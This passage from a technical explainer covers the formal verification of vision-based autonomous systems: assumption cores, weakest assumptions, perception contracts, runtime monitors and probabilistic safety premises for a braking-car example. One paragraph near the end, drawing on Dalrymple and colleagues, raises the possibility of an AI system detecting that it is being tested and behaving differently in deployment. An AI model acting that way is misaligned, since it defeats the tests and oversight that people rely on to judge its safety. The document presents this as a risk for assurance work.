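The solver takes A3 as given, so the team can use a core to analyse only the first obligation. But a core can show that the team doesn't need to meet the second. If some core omits A3, the assumptions in that core prove the claim whatever the network does. If no minimal core contains A3, then A3 wouldn't help prove the claim even if the team dropped some of the other assumptions.

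When a proof does need the component assumption, the second obligation is usually the harder one. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of it "infeasible" because the network is too complex, the camera is difficult to model mathematically, and conditions outside vary at random. A faster verifier would help only with the network. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, also account for the camera by calculating bounds on the images that each state of the system can produce. They demonstrate this on benchmark control tasks, where describing how the scene changes as the system moves is much easier than on a public road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, says that a faithful model of a complete system is generally intractable to build and verify,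 and recommends checking components separately.

### Fifty metres or thirty

Suppose the car has no radar, so the only minimal core is {A1, A2, A3, A4}. Core extraction can only keep or drop A3, not weaken it, even though any detection distance above 30 m would be enough.

If tests show that the camera detects obstacles only within 40 m, the team's proof no longer applies, even though the car is still safe.

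In this example, the engineers can find the threshold with an ordinary solver by replacing the 50 in A3 with other numbers and rerunning the proof. The proof fails at 25 m, succeeds at 37.5 m and 31.25 m, and fails at 28.125 m. If they keep halving the interval between the highest failure and the lowest success, they get closer and closer to 30 m. This works because a longer detection distance never makes the car less safe.

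The least demanding assumption depends on which variables it can include. If it can include only the camera's detection distance c, it is c > 30, because it has to cover the highest speed. If it can also include the speed v, it is c > 0.5v + v²/10, which requires only 15 m at 10 m/s.

The limit on each assumption also depends on the other assumptions, so engineers can't relax them all to their limits at once. If the camera detects obstacles at 50 m, the delay can be as long as 1.8 s. If the delay is 0.5 s, the detection distance can be as short as 31 m. With a 1.8 s delay and detection at 31 m, the car needs 27 + 22.5 = 49.5 m to stop but has only 31 m.

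If the radar is present, the least demanding condition on the two sensors together is that at least one of them detects the obstacle at more than 30 m. A manager who wants to give each sensor team a separate requirement has to decide which sensor the proof will rely on, and each of the two minimal cores corresponds to one of these choices. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the general problem of dividing one assumption among several learned components to future work.

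### Generating the weakest assumption

The weakest assumption is the condition that M₂ meets exactly when the combined system is safe. It is the loosest condition that rules out every unsafe component. For a single braking manoeuvre it is an inequality, but for a system that runs in a loop it has to describe sequences of outputs.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute such an assumption for an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The claim is that the aircraft never strays more than 8 m from the line or turns more than 35° away from it.

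The controller and the aircraft are each modelled as a labelled transition system, a set of states joined by labelled steps. In the coarsest version, the aircraft is left of centre, in the centre or right of centre, and it points left, straight or right. The network estimates both position and heading, so it can return nine estimates, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. The model lets the network return any estimate in any position, so the analysis needs no data about the network's accuracy.

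Păsăreanu and colleagues first check that the system is safe with perfect perception, which it is. This finds mistakes in the controller that have nothing to do with the network. They then build the assumption in five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft with an error state that represents any violation of the claim. Hide every step except the aircraft's true positions and the network's estimates.
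2. Work backwards from the error state. If a hidden step or a movement of the aircraft leads to an error, treat the state before it as an error too, because the network can't prevent such a step. It can avoid an error only by returning a different estimate.
3. Merge all the states that the same sequence of visible steps could lead to. If any of them is an error, treat the merged state as an error, because the sequence doesn't guarantee safety.
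4. Add a state for sequences that the controller and aircraft never produce, and place no restrictions on it.
5. Delete the error state and all the steps that lead to it. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight. Any estimate that makes the controller go straight keeps the aircraft there, even a badly wrong one such as "left of centre, pointing right". If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft ends up right of centre, pointing right. Going straight would then take it off the taxiway, and turning right again would exceed the heading limit, so the next estimate must make the controller turn left. Three of the nine estimates do so: "centre, pointing right", "right of centre, pointing straight" and the correct one, "right of centre, pointing right".

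The assumption stays small when the model becomes more detailed, as these results for different numbers of possible estimates show.

| Possible estimates | States in controller and aircraft model | States in assumption | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 |
| 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.40 |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 |

An assumption with 301 states is still hard for a person to review, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also extract rules about single images. One rule requires the network to return one of the three estimates listed above for any image taken when the aircraft is at least 2.7 m right of centre and points more than about 11.7° to the right. A network that follows all these rules also meets the weakest assumption, although the rules can be stricter than necessary. Testers can check each rule against individual labelled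 images, and each rule is easier to satisfy than a requirement to return the correct estimate. The team's industrial partner uses the rules to help write requirements for the network, which previously had no specification.

### Monitoring the assumption at runtime

Păsăreanu and colleagues also use the assumption in a monitor, a program that checks the network's estimates while the aircraft is moving. If an estimate would break the assumption, the monitor stops the system before the controller can act on it, so nobody has to prove that the network meets the assumption. Stopping must be safe, however, which is more plausible for a taxiing aircraft than for one about to land.

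The full assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, but the system uses a network because it can't observe that position directly. A practical monitor therefore has to work from the estimates alone, which can make it stricter. Suppose a wheel sometimes slips, so that after a right turn the aircraft may be right of centre or still in the centre. If the monitor could observe that the aircraft was still in the centre, it could accept any estimate next. Since it can't, it must accept only estimates that lead to a left turn in both cases. In the algorithm, hiding the true positions makes step 3 merge more states, and a merged state allows only the estimates that are safe in all the states it combines. Păsăreanu and colleagues state as a general result that hiding this information never adds to the sequences an assumption allows.

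In the paper's taxiing model, the monitor can work out the aircraft's true position from the estimates it has already read, because the starting position is known and every command has exactly one result. The guarantee therefore depends on the aircraft moving exactly as the model predicts, and engineers should list that prediction as an assumption in the safety case.

The camera on the braking car is a worse case because it reports nothing both when the road is empty and when the network misses an obstacle. Without the radar, a monitor that reads only this output would have to stop the car whenever the camera reported nothing. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the weakest assumption can be empty, meaning that no condition on the outputs the monitor can read guarantees safety.

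A monitor that keeps aborting is also of little use. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a table of the network's errors to estimate how often the monitor would abort. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to build such a table by counting how often the network returns each estimate for each true position in a set of 11,108 images. When the aircraft was left of centre, for example, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. When the aircraft is right of centre and points right, the published figures imply a 26% chance that the next estimate breaks the assumption.

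For each of two versions of the network, the probability of a violation approached 1 as the journey got longer, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. The monitored system is therefore safe in the model but will eventually stop. These probabilities also depend on the images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) later divided the images into bright and dark sets and built a separate table for each.

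### Learning a perception contract

The weakest assumption takes no account of the network that the engineers actually have. It might require accuracy that the network can't achieve, or carefully permit errors that it never makes. A perception contract is a component assumption that engineers build from both the safety proof and the network's measured errors. For each true state of the system, it gives a set of acceptable estimates. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require two things of it:

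- **Conformance**: in every state and environment that the contract covers, the network's estimate is in the acceptable set.
- **Correctness**: the system is safe if the controller receives any estimate from the acceptable set.

The assume-guarantee rule requires that the network satisfy its contract and that the contract be strong enough to prove the claim. Any network satisfies a contract that accepts every estimate, but nothing can be proved from that contract. If the contract accepts only perfect estimates, it may be enough to prove the claim, but no real network will satisfy it.

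In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues built an early version for a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using the network LaneNet. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into cells. For each cell, they estimated the network's typical bias by regression on simulated images and used it to set the centre of the acceptable region. A solver then found the estimate nearest the centre that could make the controller break the safety proof's invariant, and they set the region's radius just short of that estimate. With 160 cells, several had more than 90% of the network's estimates inside the acceptable region.

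In the cells near the middle of the lane, however, almost none did, even though the car is safest there. The cause was the invariant, which required that the car's deviation from a centred, aligned position never increase. When the deviation is almost zero, nearly any error in perception increases it. Hsieh and colleagues then tried an invariant that only required the deviation to stay below a fixed limit. The problem in the middle disappeared, and the remaining poor cells were those where the car was in danger. A contract can therefore be stricter than safety requires, because it has to support a particular proof. A team whose network fails a contract should check the invariant before retraining the network.

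*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) uses a more flexible method on the same kind of car. The method starts with pairs of true and estimated values from 24,144 simulated images, and a solver labels each pair as safe or unsafe for the invariant. A program learns a decision tree that separates the two groups, and this tree is the proposed contract. The solver then searches for a pair that the contract accepts but would break the invariant. If it finds one, the program adds the pair to the unsafe examples and learns a new tree.

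One of the resulting contracts applies when the car is 0.6 m to 1.2 m left of the centre line and points towards it. Let e be the error in the estimated position, in metres, and h the error in the estimated heading, in radians. If e + h is below 0.163, the contract requires only that h be below 0.132, or about 7.6°. Otherwise, a different pair of inequalities applies. The limit on h is one-sided because errors in the other direction make the car steer harder towards the centre line. Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand. They add that the most general contract might be too complex to express in their logic, so a learned contract is usually sufficient for the proof but not the most general one.

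The experiment divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions and allowed speeds from 2.5 to 3 m/s. The method found a contract for every region when the invariant tolerated small deviations near the centre and the contracts could refer to true and estimated values separately. In 30 regions, all the training images were safe. On images from 800 new simulated drives, the contracts correctly classified 99.89% of estimates in those 30 regions and 88.57% in the others.

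Astorga and colleagues did not always fully prove even the correctness half. Rounding and approximations sometimes made the solver, Gurobi, return false counterexamples. When it returned only false ones, they accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that this is not technically a proof. A safety team should recheck such a contract with a more exact solver before relying on a core that includes it.

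### Assumptions about the environment

The lane-keeping studies fixed the lighting and road conditions in advance. Li, Yang and colleagues also search for the conditions in which a contract can work. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that lands using a camera. It begins 2.3 km from the touchdown point and must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. The brightness of the daylight and the sun's angle vary.

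The algorithm learns a contract from images taken in all these conditions, then calculates where the aircraft could go given any estimate the contract accepts. If the aircraft could leave the boxes, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, removes the lighting conditions in which the network performs worst, and learns a new contract. If some group of starting positions leads entirely outside the boxes, the algorithm reports a counterexample.

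For one set of starting positions, the algorithm succeeded after 12 rounds. The aircraft stayed within the boxes in all 30 simulations under the remaining lighting conditions, but left them in eight of ten under conditions the algorithm had removed. Surprisingly, the removed conditions included some with nearly normal brightness, in which the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the network to find its markings. The same angles caused no trouble in dimmer light.

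A contract like this makes the conditions explicit, but A3 leaves out the weather. That is why A6, the assumption about visibility, was in no minimal core.

The network met the landing contract on 92.4% of the samples, so it broke the contract about once in every 13 estimates. In a second case study, of a drone flying through gates, conformance was only 72.4%. The rule requires the network to meet the assumption every time, so strictly speaking neither system has a safety proof. All 20 drone simulations under the accepted conditions were still safe, which suggests that the system can tolerate some violations. Deciding how much such percentages are worth as evidence is a statistical question. They also apply only to conditions like those in the data. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a new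 environment can violate the assumptions behind such a proof.

### Contracts at runtime

A perception contract compares an estimate with the true value, which a car can't measure on an ordinary road. Astorga and colleagues suggest monitoring contracts in places where extra sensors measure the car's true position. This can reveal dangers that the car's behaviour doesn't. In one image, LaneNet detected only two lanes on a three-lane road. The mistake didn't break the invariant at low speed but would have done so at a higher one. A test of the car's behaviour at low speed would have missed the mistake, but the estimate violated the contract, which requires estimates to be safe at every speed.

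The contract can also be inverted, so that it takes an estimate and returns a region likely to contain the true value. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to do this and used it to land a real quadcopter on a pad whose position the quadcopter estimated from camera images. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide. It did so with the inverse contract and failed without it.

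*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* applies the same idea to simulated cruise control. A program finds the states that could have produced the current estimate, picks the riskiest, and has the controller act as if the car were in that state. Given perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios, which combined different roads, weather and controllers. With the real perception networks, it crashed or left its lane in 45. The correction made 33 of these safe, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was sometimes outside the set that the program considered, so the contract's conformance condition failed.

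Unlike the taxiing monitor, this method doesn't need to stop the vehicle, but its correction is guaranteed to work only if the inverse contract is right about the network's errors. On test data, the inverse contract contained the true state 91.2% of the time. The taxiing monitor's guarantee doesn't depend on how the network behaves.

*Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends perception contracts from claims that a system stays within a safe region to claims that it is stable, meaning that it settles towards a desired state.

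### Selecting, generating and learning

The table compares what each method would give for the braking car without its radar. The figures in the last row are invented for illustration.

| Method | What it needs | Assumption about the camera | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting (core extraction) | A list of assumptions | Detects obstacles at 50 m or more | Can't change an entry |
| Generating (weakest assumption) | A model of the rest of the system | Detects obstacles at more than 30 m | Ignores what the network can do |
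| Learning (perception contract) | The same model and labelled images | Detects obstacles at 38 m or more if visibility is at least 200 m | Reliable only in conditions like those in the data |

A safety team can use all three in turn, and should start with core extraction because it takes the least work. With the radar in place, one core omits A3, so a team that trusts everything in that core can spend its effort on something other than A3.

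If the team doesn't trust the radar, it needs an assumption about the camera. Generating the weakest one gives the testers a target, because they then know that a detection at 35 m is good enough and one at 29 m is not. They know this before anyone has trained a network, so the developers can use the threshold as a requirement.

Suppose the tests then show that the camera detects obstacles at 38 m in clear air but often at less than 30 m in fog. The team replaces A3 with the learned assumption in the last row of the table, checks that the list is still consistent, and extracts the cores again. Without the radar, the only minimal core now contains A1, A2, A4, A6 and the new assumption about the camera. This core shows that the proof depends on the weather, which was already true but did not appear in the earlier cores.

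The team should keep the 38 m version in the file even though the proof needs only a little over 30 m. If the brakes slow the car at only 4 m/s², it will need 35.6 m to stop. Once the team has corrected A2, the proof will still succeed with the 38 m assumption, but it would fail with the weakest one. The weakest assumption is more useful for measuring the margin, which here is 8 m. The margin allows for some error in the other assumptions, but only if the camera detects obstacles at 38 m, and the team's only evidence for that is its test images.

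## Assumptions supported only by data or probability

No set of test images can show that the camera detects every obstacle at 50 m or more. At best, the team can report that the camera detected the obstacle at that range in 99.9% of tests. If A3 covers every encounter with an obstacle, a single failure makes it false, and the proof no longer applies.

The team can still apply the proof to one encounter at a time. The car stops in any encounter where A1, A2, A4 and at least one of the two sensor assumptions are true, so it can fail to stop only when each minimal core contains a false assumption. The safety claim then depends on how often the assumptions are false, and in what combinations.

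### From a test record to a premise

Suppose the camera detected the obstacle in 999 of 1,000 tests. To use this result, the team needs a premise about frequency, such as f3 ≤ 0.001, where f3 is the share of encounters in which A3 is false. A solver can handle this premise like any other inequality.

The test record doesn't quite support that figure, because a less reliable camera could have produced the same result by chance. With one failure in 1,000 tests, the usual 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 4.7 in 1,000. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tests without a failure. The 95% describes the method, which gives a correct limit in at least 95% of test campaigns, and is not the probability that this particular limit is correct. The solver treats f3 ≤ 0.0047 the same way whether the team used a 95% limit or a 60% one, so someone has to record the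 confidence level next to the formula.

Putting all the uncertainty into the premises keeps the argument deductive, as Rushby recommends. But Kyburg (2013) argues in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* that this takes a lot of computation and doesn't reflect how people argue.

These limits also assume that the tests resemble deployment. Let t3 be the camera's failure rate in test conditions. The tests put a limit on t3, but the safety claim needs a limit on f3, so the argument requires a linking premise such as f3 ≤ t3. If engineers write this premise down and label it, it will appear in every core that relies on the test results, though a solver can't check whether it is true. Engineers can easily leave the premise out by entering the test result directly as a limit on f3, and then no core will contain it.

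### The chance of losing the proof

Suppose A3 is false in 1 of 1,000 encounters, A5 in 1 of 100, and A1, A2 and A4 in 1 of a million each. The proof is lost when every member of some correction set is false. The correction sets, worked out earlier, are {A1}, {A2}, {A4} and {A3, A5}, so

P(proof lost) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.000001 + 0.000001 + P(A3 and A5 both false).

This sum is valid no matter how the failures are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. The last term is different because the two sensors' failure rates don't determine how often both fail together.

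| What the team knows about the sensors | Both fail, at most | Proof lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| They fail independently | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 100,000 |
| A shared power fault stops both in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and they otherwise fail independently | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Without information about dependence, the only limit on how often both sensors fail together is the camera's failure rate, the smaller of the two. That limit would be the same if the car had no radar, so the second minimal core adds nothing to the guarantee until somebody learns how the failures are related. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) makes the more general point that a formula linking a system's assumptions is "of limited use" without information about dependence.

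Independence accounts for the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1.3 in 100,000, yet it was in neither core because the original query described a single encounter and independence concerns many. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) states the independence condition explicitly when it multiplies the failure rates of redundant components, such as several kinds of sensor in a car or a group of AI models that look for malicious inputs. Independence is especially doubtful for the AI models, since models trained on similar data may well miss the same attacks.

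To test the condition directly and support a joint failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the team would need about 300,000 encounters, with at least one sensor working in each.

If the background constraints are correct, all these figures are upper limits on how often the car fails to stop. The true rate may be lower because the car can stop even when the proof no longer holds, as in the earlier example of a car travelling at 16 m/s.

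The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) describes similar limits that philosophers worked out decades ago. Suppes proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the premises' uncertainties, where a statement's uncertainty is one minus its probability. This limit can be needlessly high because it counts premises that the proof doesn't need. Adams and Levine therefore weighted each premise's uncertainty by 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest correction set that contains the premise. A premise in no correction set has a weight of zero. In the encyclopedia's example, the limit falls from 9/11 to 3/11.

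In the braking argument, the weights are 1 for A1, A2 and A4, ½ for each sensor and 0 for A6. The limit is then about 5.5 in 1,000, which is correct but looser than the 1 in 1,000 above, because Adams and Levine's formula averages the two sensors' failure rates and the table uses the smaller one. Hailperin and Nilsson used linear programming to find the best possible limits, including when engineers know only a range for each premise's probability.

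### Putting independence into a core

Engineers can make the independence premise explicit by giving the solver constraints on failure frequencies. Let F1 to F5 be the premises that A1 to A5 fail no more often than the rates given above, and let IND be the premise that the sensors fail independently. The background contains the sum from the correction sets and the rule that the sensors can't both fail more often than either one fails. The minimal cores now depend on how strong a claim the team wants to prove.

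| Claim: the proof is lost in at most | Minimal cores |
|---|---|
| 2 in 100 encounters | {F1, F2, F3, F4} and {F1, F2, F4, F5} |
| 2 in 1,000 encounters | {F1, F2, F3, F4} |
| 2 in 100,000 encounters | {F1, F2, F3, F4, F5, IND} |

Either sensor is enough to support the weakest claim, as in the original argument. The middle claim needs the camera, and the radar fails too often to help. The strongest claim needs both sensors and the assumption that they are independent. The argument can do without the camera only if the team accepts the weakest claim, but a reviewer who saw only the original cores might conclude that the camera is never needed.

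### Questions that stay monotone

The standard search for minimal cores still works on this table. Marques-Silva and Janota call a yes-or-no test on sets monotone if every set that contains a passing set also passes. They show that many problems amount to finding a minimal set that passes a monotone test, so the same algorithms can solve them. The frequency query is monotone because each premise rules out some of the ways failures could be distributed, so adding a premise never makes the worst remaining case worse.

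One of their examples of a non-monotone test is whether a set has an odd number of members. A set of three passes, but removing any one member leaves two, which fails. Deletion would therefore keep all three, even though any one of them would pass alone.

The same thing can happen when engineers ask how likely a claim is *given* certain facts. Suppose they want at least a 99% chance that the camera detects the obstacle:

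| Known facts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| The sun is low | 95% |
| The camera has a dark filter | 98% |
| The sun is low and the camera has a dark filter | 99.5% |

If deletion starts with both facts, it can't drop either one, because the chance would fall below 99%. Yet the claim passes without any facts, so adding a fact can make a passing claim fail. *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals* (2022) likewise holds that a logic for uncertain premises should be non-monotonic. For example, we may accept that the camera will detect an obstacle ahead, but not that it will do so with mud on the lens.

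Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) met this problem in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, where they relaxed the explanations described earlier for neural networks. Each relaxed explanation is a set of input values that preserves a classifier's answer with at least a chosen probability. In one example, fixing two of three inputs guarantees the answer, while fixing one preserves it in 15 of 16 cases, which is enough for a threshold of 93%. Deleting inputs one at a time guarantees only that no single input can be dropped from the final set, and dropping several together might still meet the threshold. In experiments on fairly simple classifiers, such as decision trees, the sets were usually minimal anyway. The figure of 15 in 16 depends on treating every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is another premise about the world that the explanation doesn't list.

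A safety team can avoid the problem by keeping conditional reasoning out of the core search. Statisticians use the evidence to set limits such as f3 ≤ 0.001, and the solver takes those limits as premises. If new evidence suggests the camera is less reliable, the team changes the limit and runs the query again.

### Cores for programs with random choices

Some verification tools already extract cores from probabilistic proofs. *Error Localization, Certificates, and Hints for Probabilistic Program Verification via Slicing* (Schröer, Haase and Katoen, 2025) gives the example of a computer that flips a coin to choose between two routes for each packet. One route never loses a packet, and the other loses 0.05% of them. The proof that at least 99% arrive doesn't need the coin to be fair, because even the worse route delivers 99.95%. If the claim were 99.96%, the proof would need an assumption about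 the coin, because the worse route alone would fall short, while a fair coin gives an average of 99.975%.

In their system, removing an assumption can only make a claim harder to prove, so they can use unsatisfiable cores and enumerate minimal ones. This isn't guaranteed for other kinds of statement, but removing them can reveal a weak claim. For example, one of their programs is meant to pick an item at random from a list of n, but has a bug. The claim is that no item has more than a 1/n chance of being picked. The buggy program satisfies this claim and would still satisfy it if the main loop ran only once, which suggests that the claim doesn't capture what the programmer wanted.

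A failed probability claim can also have something like a core, although a failed ordinary proof has none. Schröer and colleagues consider a program that uses two fair coins to produce a number from 0 to 3. The claim that it produces 2 or 3 at most a third of the time is false, because each number has a probability of one quarter. Neither exceeds the limit alone, but together they do. *High-level Counterexamples for Probabilistic Automata* (Wimmer, Jansen and colleagues, 2013) looks for the smallest set of commands in a model that can push the probability of failure over its limit. Engineers have to change at least one of those commands to correct the system. The problem is NP-complete, and the paper solves it with mixed-integer linear programming.

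### When the world or the network changes

Suppose the camera fails in 0.05% of encounters in clear air and 5.05% in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the company starts selling the car in a region where 10% of encounters happen in fog, the rate rises to 5.5 in 1,000. The network hasn't changed and the deduction is still valid, but the premise about the camera's failure rate is now false.

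Retraining the network leaves every formula and core unchanged, because the query doesn't encode the network. The solver therefore can't detect when the test record describes a network the car no longer uses, so the team has to test again after each change.

Retesting the camera alone may not be enough. Suppose the old network's failures were unrelated to the radar's, while the retrained one fails only in heavy rain, when the radar fails too. The camera's overall failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000, so testing each sensor separately would give the same results as before. But the upper limit on the probability of losing the proof would rise from 1.3 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, because the sensors would no longer fail independently.

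Dalrymple and colleagues point out that deployment can itself change the conditions a system operates in. For instance, people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, so a good record from earlier test drives might no longer apply. They also argue that powerful AI is likely to create new situations, so developers should assume that conditions will shift. In the worst case, an AI system could detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The results would then accurately describe its behavior in tests but not in deployment, and running more of the same tests wouldn't help.

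### What a quantitative guarantee requires

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone can't provide enough assurance for the most dangerous AI systems. They propose "guaranteed safe" AI, which has three components:

- A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what the developers don't know about them.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
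- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

In the braking example, the stopping formula and the assumptions act as the world model, the claim is the specification, and the solver is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ordinary test suites near the bottom. A strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where the verifier can measure how much of the possible behaviour remains uncovered after a limited amount of testing. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to check.

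The guarantee is relative to the world model, so an error in the model can undermine it. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps per second, this lower bound is about 96% for an hour of operation and 42% for a day. Even a very accurate model therefore gives a weak guarantee over long periods, unless the developers can show that most of its errors are harmless. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, which a solver can't do.

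Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate how often those assumptions will fail for a system that deals with the public. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for autonomous cars includes monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup system if they don't.

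### Tracking premises in operation

Dynamic assurance means checking a safety case against measurements while the system is in use. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) attach safety indicators to the claims and assumptions in a safety case. An indicator might require that a certain protection fail no more than twice in ten taxiing operations.

Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to follow the centre line of a runway. A protection system should disengage the network when the aircraft strays too far. It worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability was 75%. To use the runway more efficiently, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network. By the original standard, the protection failed in four of the next ten operations. Combining the two sets of results gives 30 successes in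 42 attempts, or 71%.

The estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rose from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. Denney and Pai then suppose that the operators also delay emergency braking, which raises the estimate to 2.4 in 10,000. This exceeds the safety target, even if no aircraft has left the runway. They call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift, and an accident count would not reveal it until too late.

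The numbers are only illustrative, but the method depends on how well the tests represent operation. The 32 flight tests took place before the operators changed the procedure, so combining them with the later results may hide some of the decline. The later results alone give a reliability of 60%, but they cover only ten operations. A protection that was still 75% reliable would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten operations.

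Ruchkin and colleagues track assumptions over much shorter periods, while a vehicle is moving. They first prove that the vehicle is safe if a logical combination of assumptions holds. A separate monitor for each assumption then estimates the probability that it holds, and a formula combines the estimates. In simulations of a car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, the product of two monitors' estimates predicted safety better than either estimate alone. For the car, the combined monitor gave a safe case a higher score than an unsafe one 78% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for the separate monitors.

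The combined monitor could still be overconfident. In both studies, it overstated the probability of safety by about 18 percentage points on average in its worst range of estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues treat the assumptions as conditionally independent, which they consider cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. The team should worry about such a shared cause when it relies on a pair of backup sensors. A shared failure is also hard to monitor, because neither sensor reports anything unusual when both miss an obstacle.

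### Deciding where to test

Cores and correction sets can help a team decide which tests would improve its guarantee most. The table shows the upper bound on how often the proof would no longer apply, per million encounters, if further tests justified dividing one assumption's failure rate by ten.

| Assumption with a tenfold lower failure rate | Sensors independent | Dependence unknown |
|---|---|---|
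| None | 13 | 1,003 |
| A3 (camera) | 4 | 103 |
| A5 (radar) | 4 | 1,003 |
| A1 (speed) | 12.1 | 1,002.1 |

A1 is necessary, but it fails so rarely that testing it further hardly matters. Better evidence about the radar is valuable if the sensors fail independently, but makes no difference if their independence is unknown. In that case, evidence of independence would be most valuable, reducing the limit from 1,003 to 13. The team should therefore test the members of a correction set together, in the same encounters, as well as one by one.

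The main argument against using cores to choose what to test is that a team can miss something important. A6, the visibility assumption, is in no core, so a team that tested only the assumptions in cores would not check how often the car meets fog, which accounted for about half of the camera's failures in the example above. The team could also spend its whole budget on the radar core and never find out that both sensors fail in heavy rain.

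A sensible compromise is to set aside part of the test budget for conditions chosen without reference to the cores, such as a random sample of real journeys, and use the cores to choose the rest. If the random sample reveals failures that the formulas don't explain, the team should revise the formulas and extract the cores again before planning more tests.
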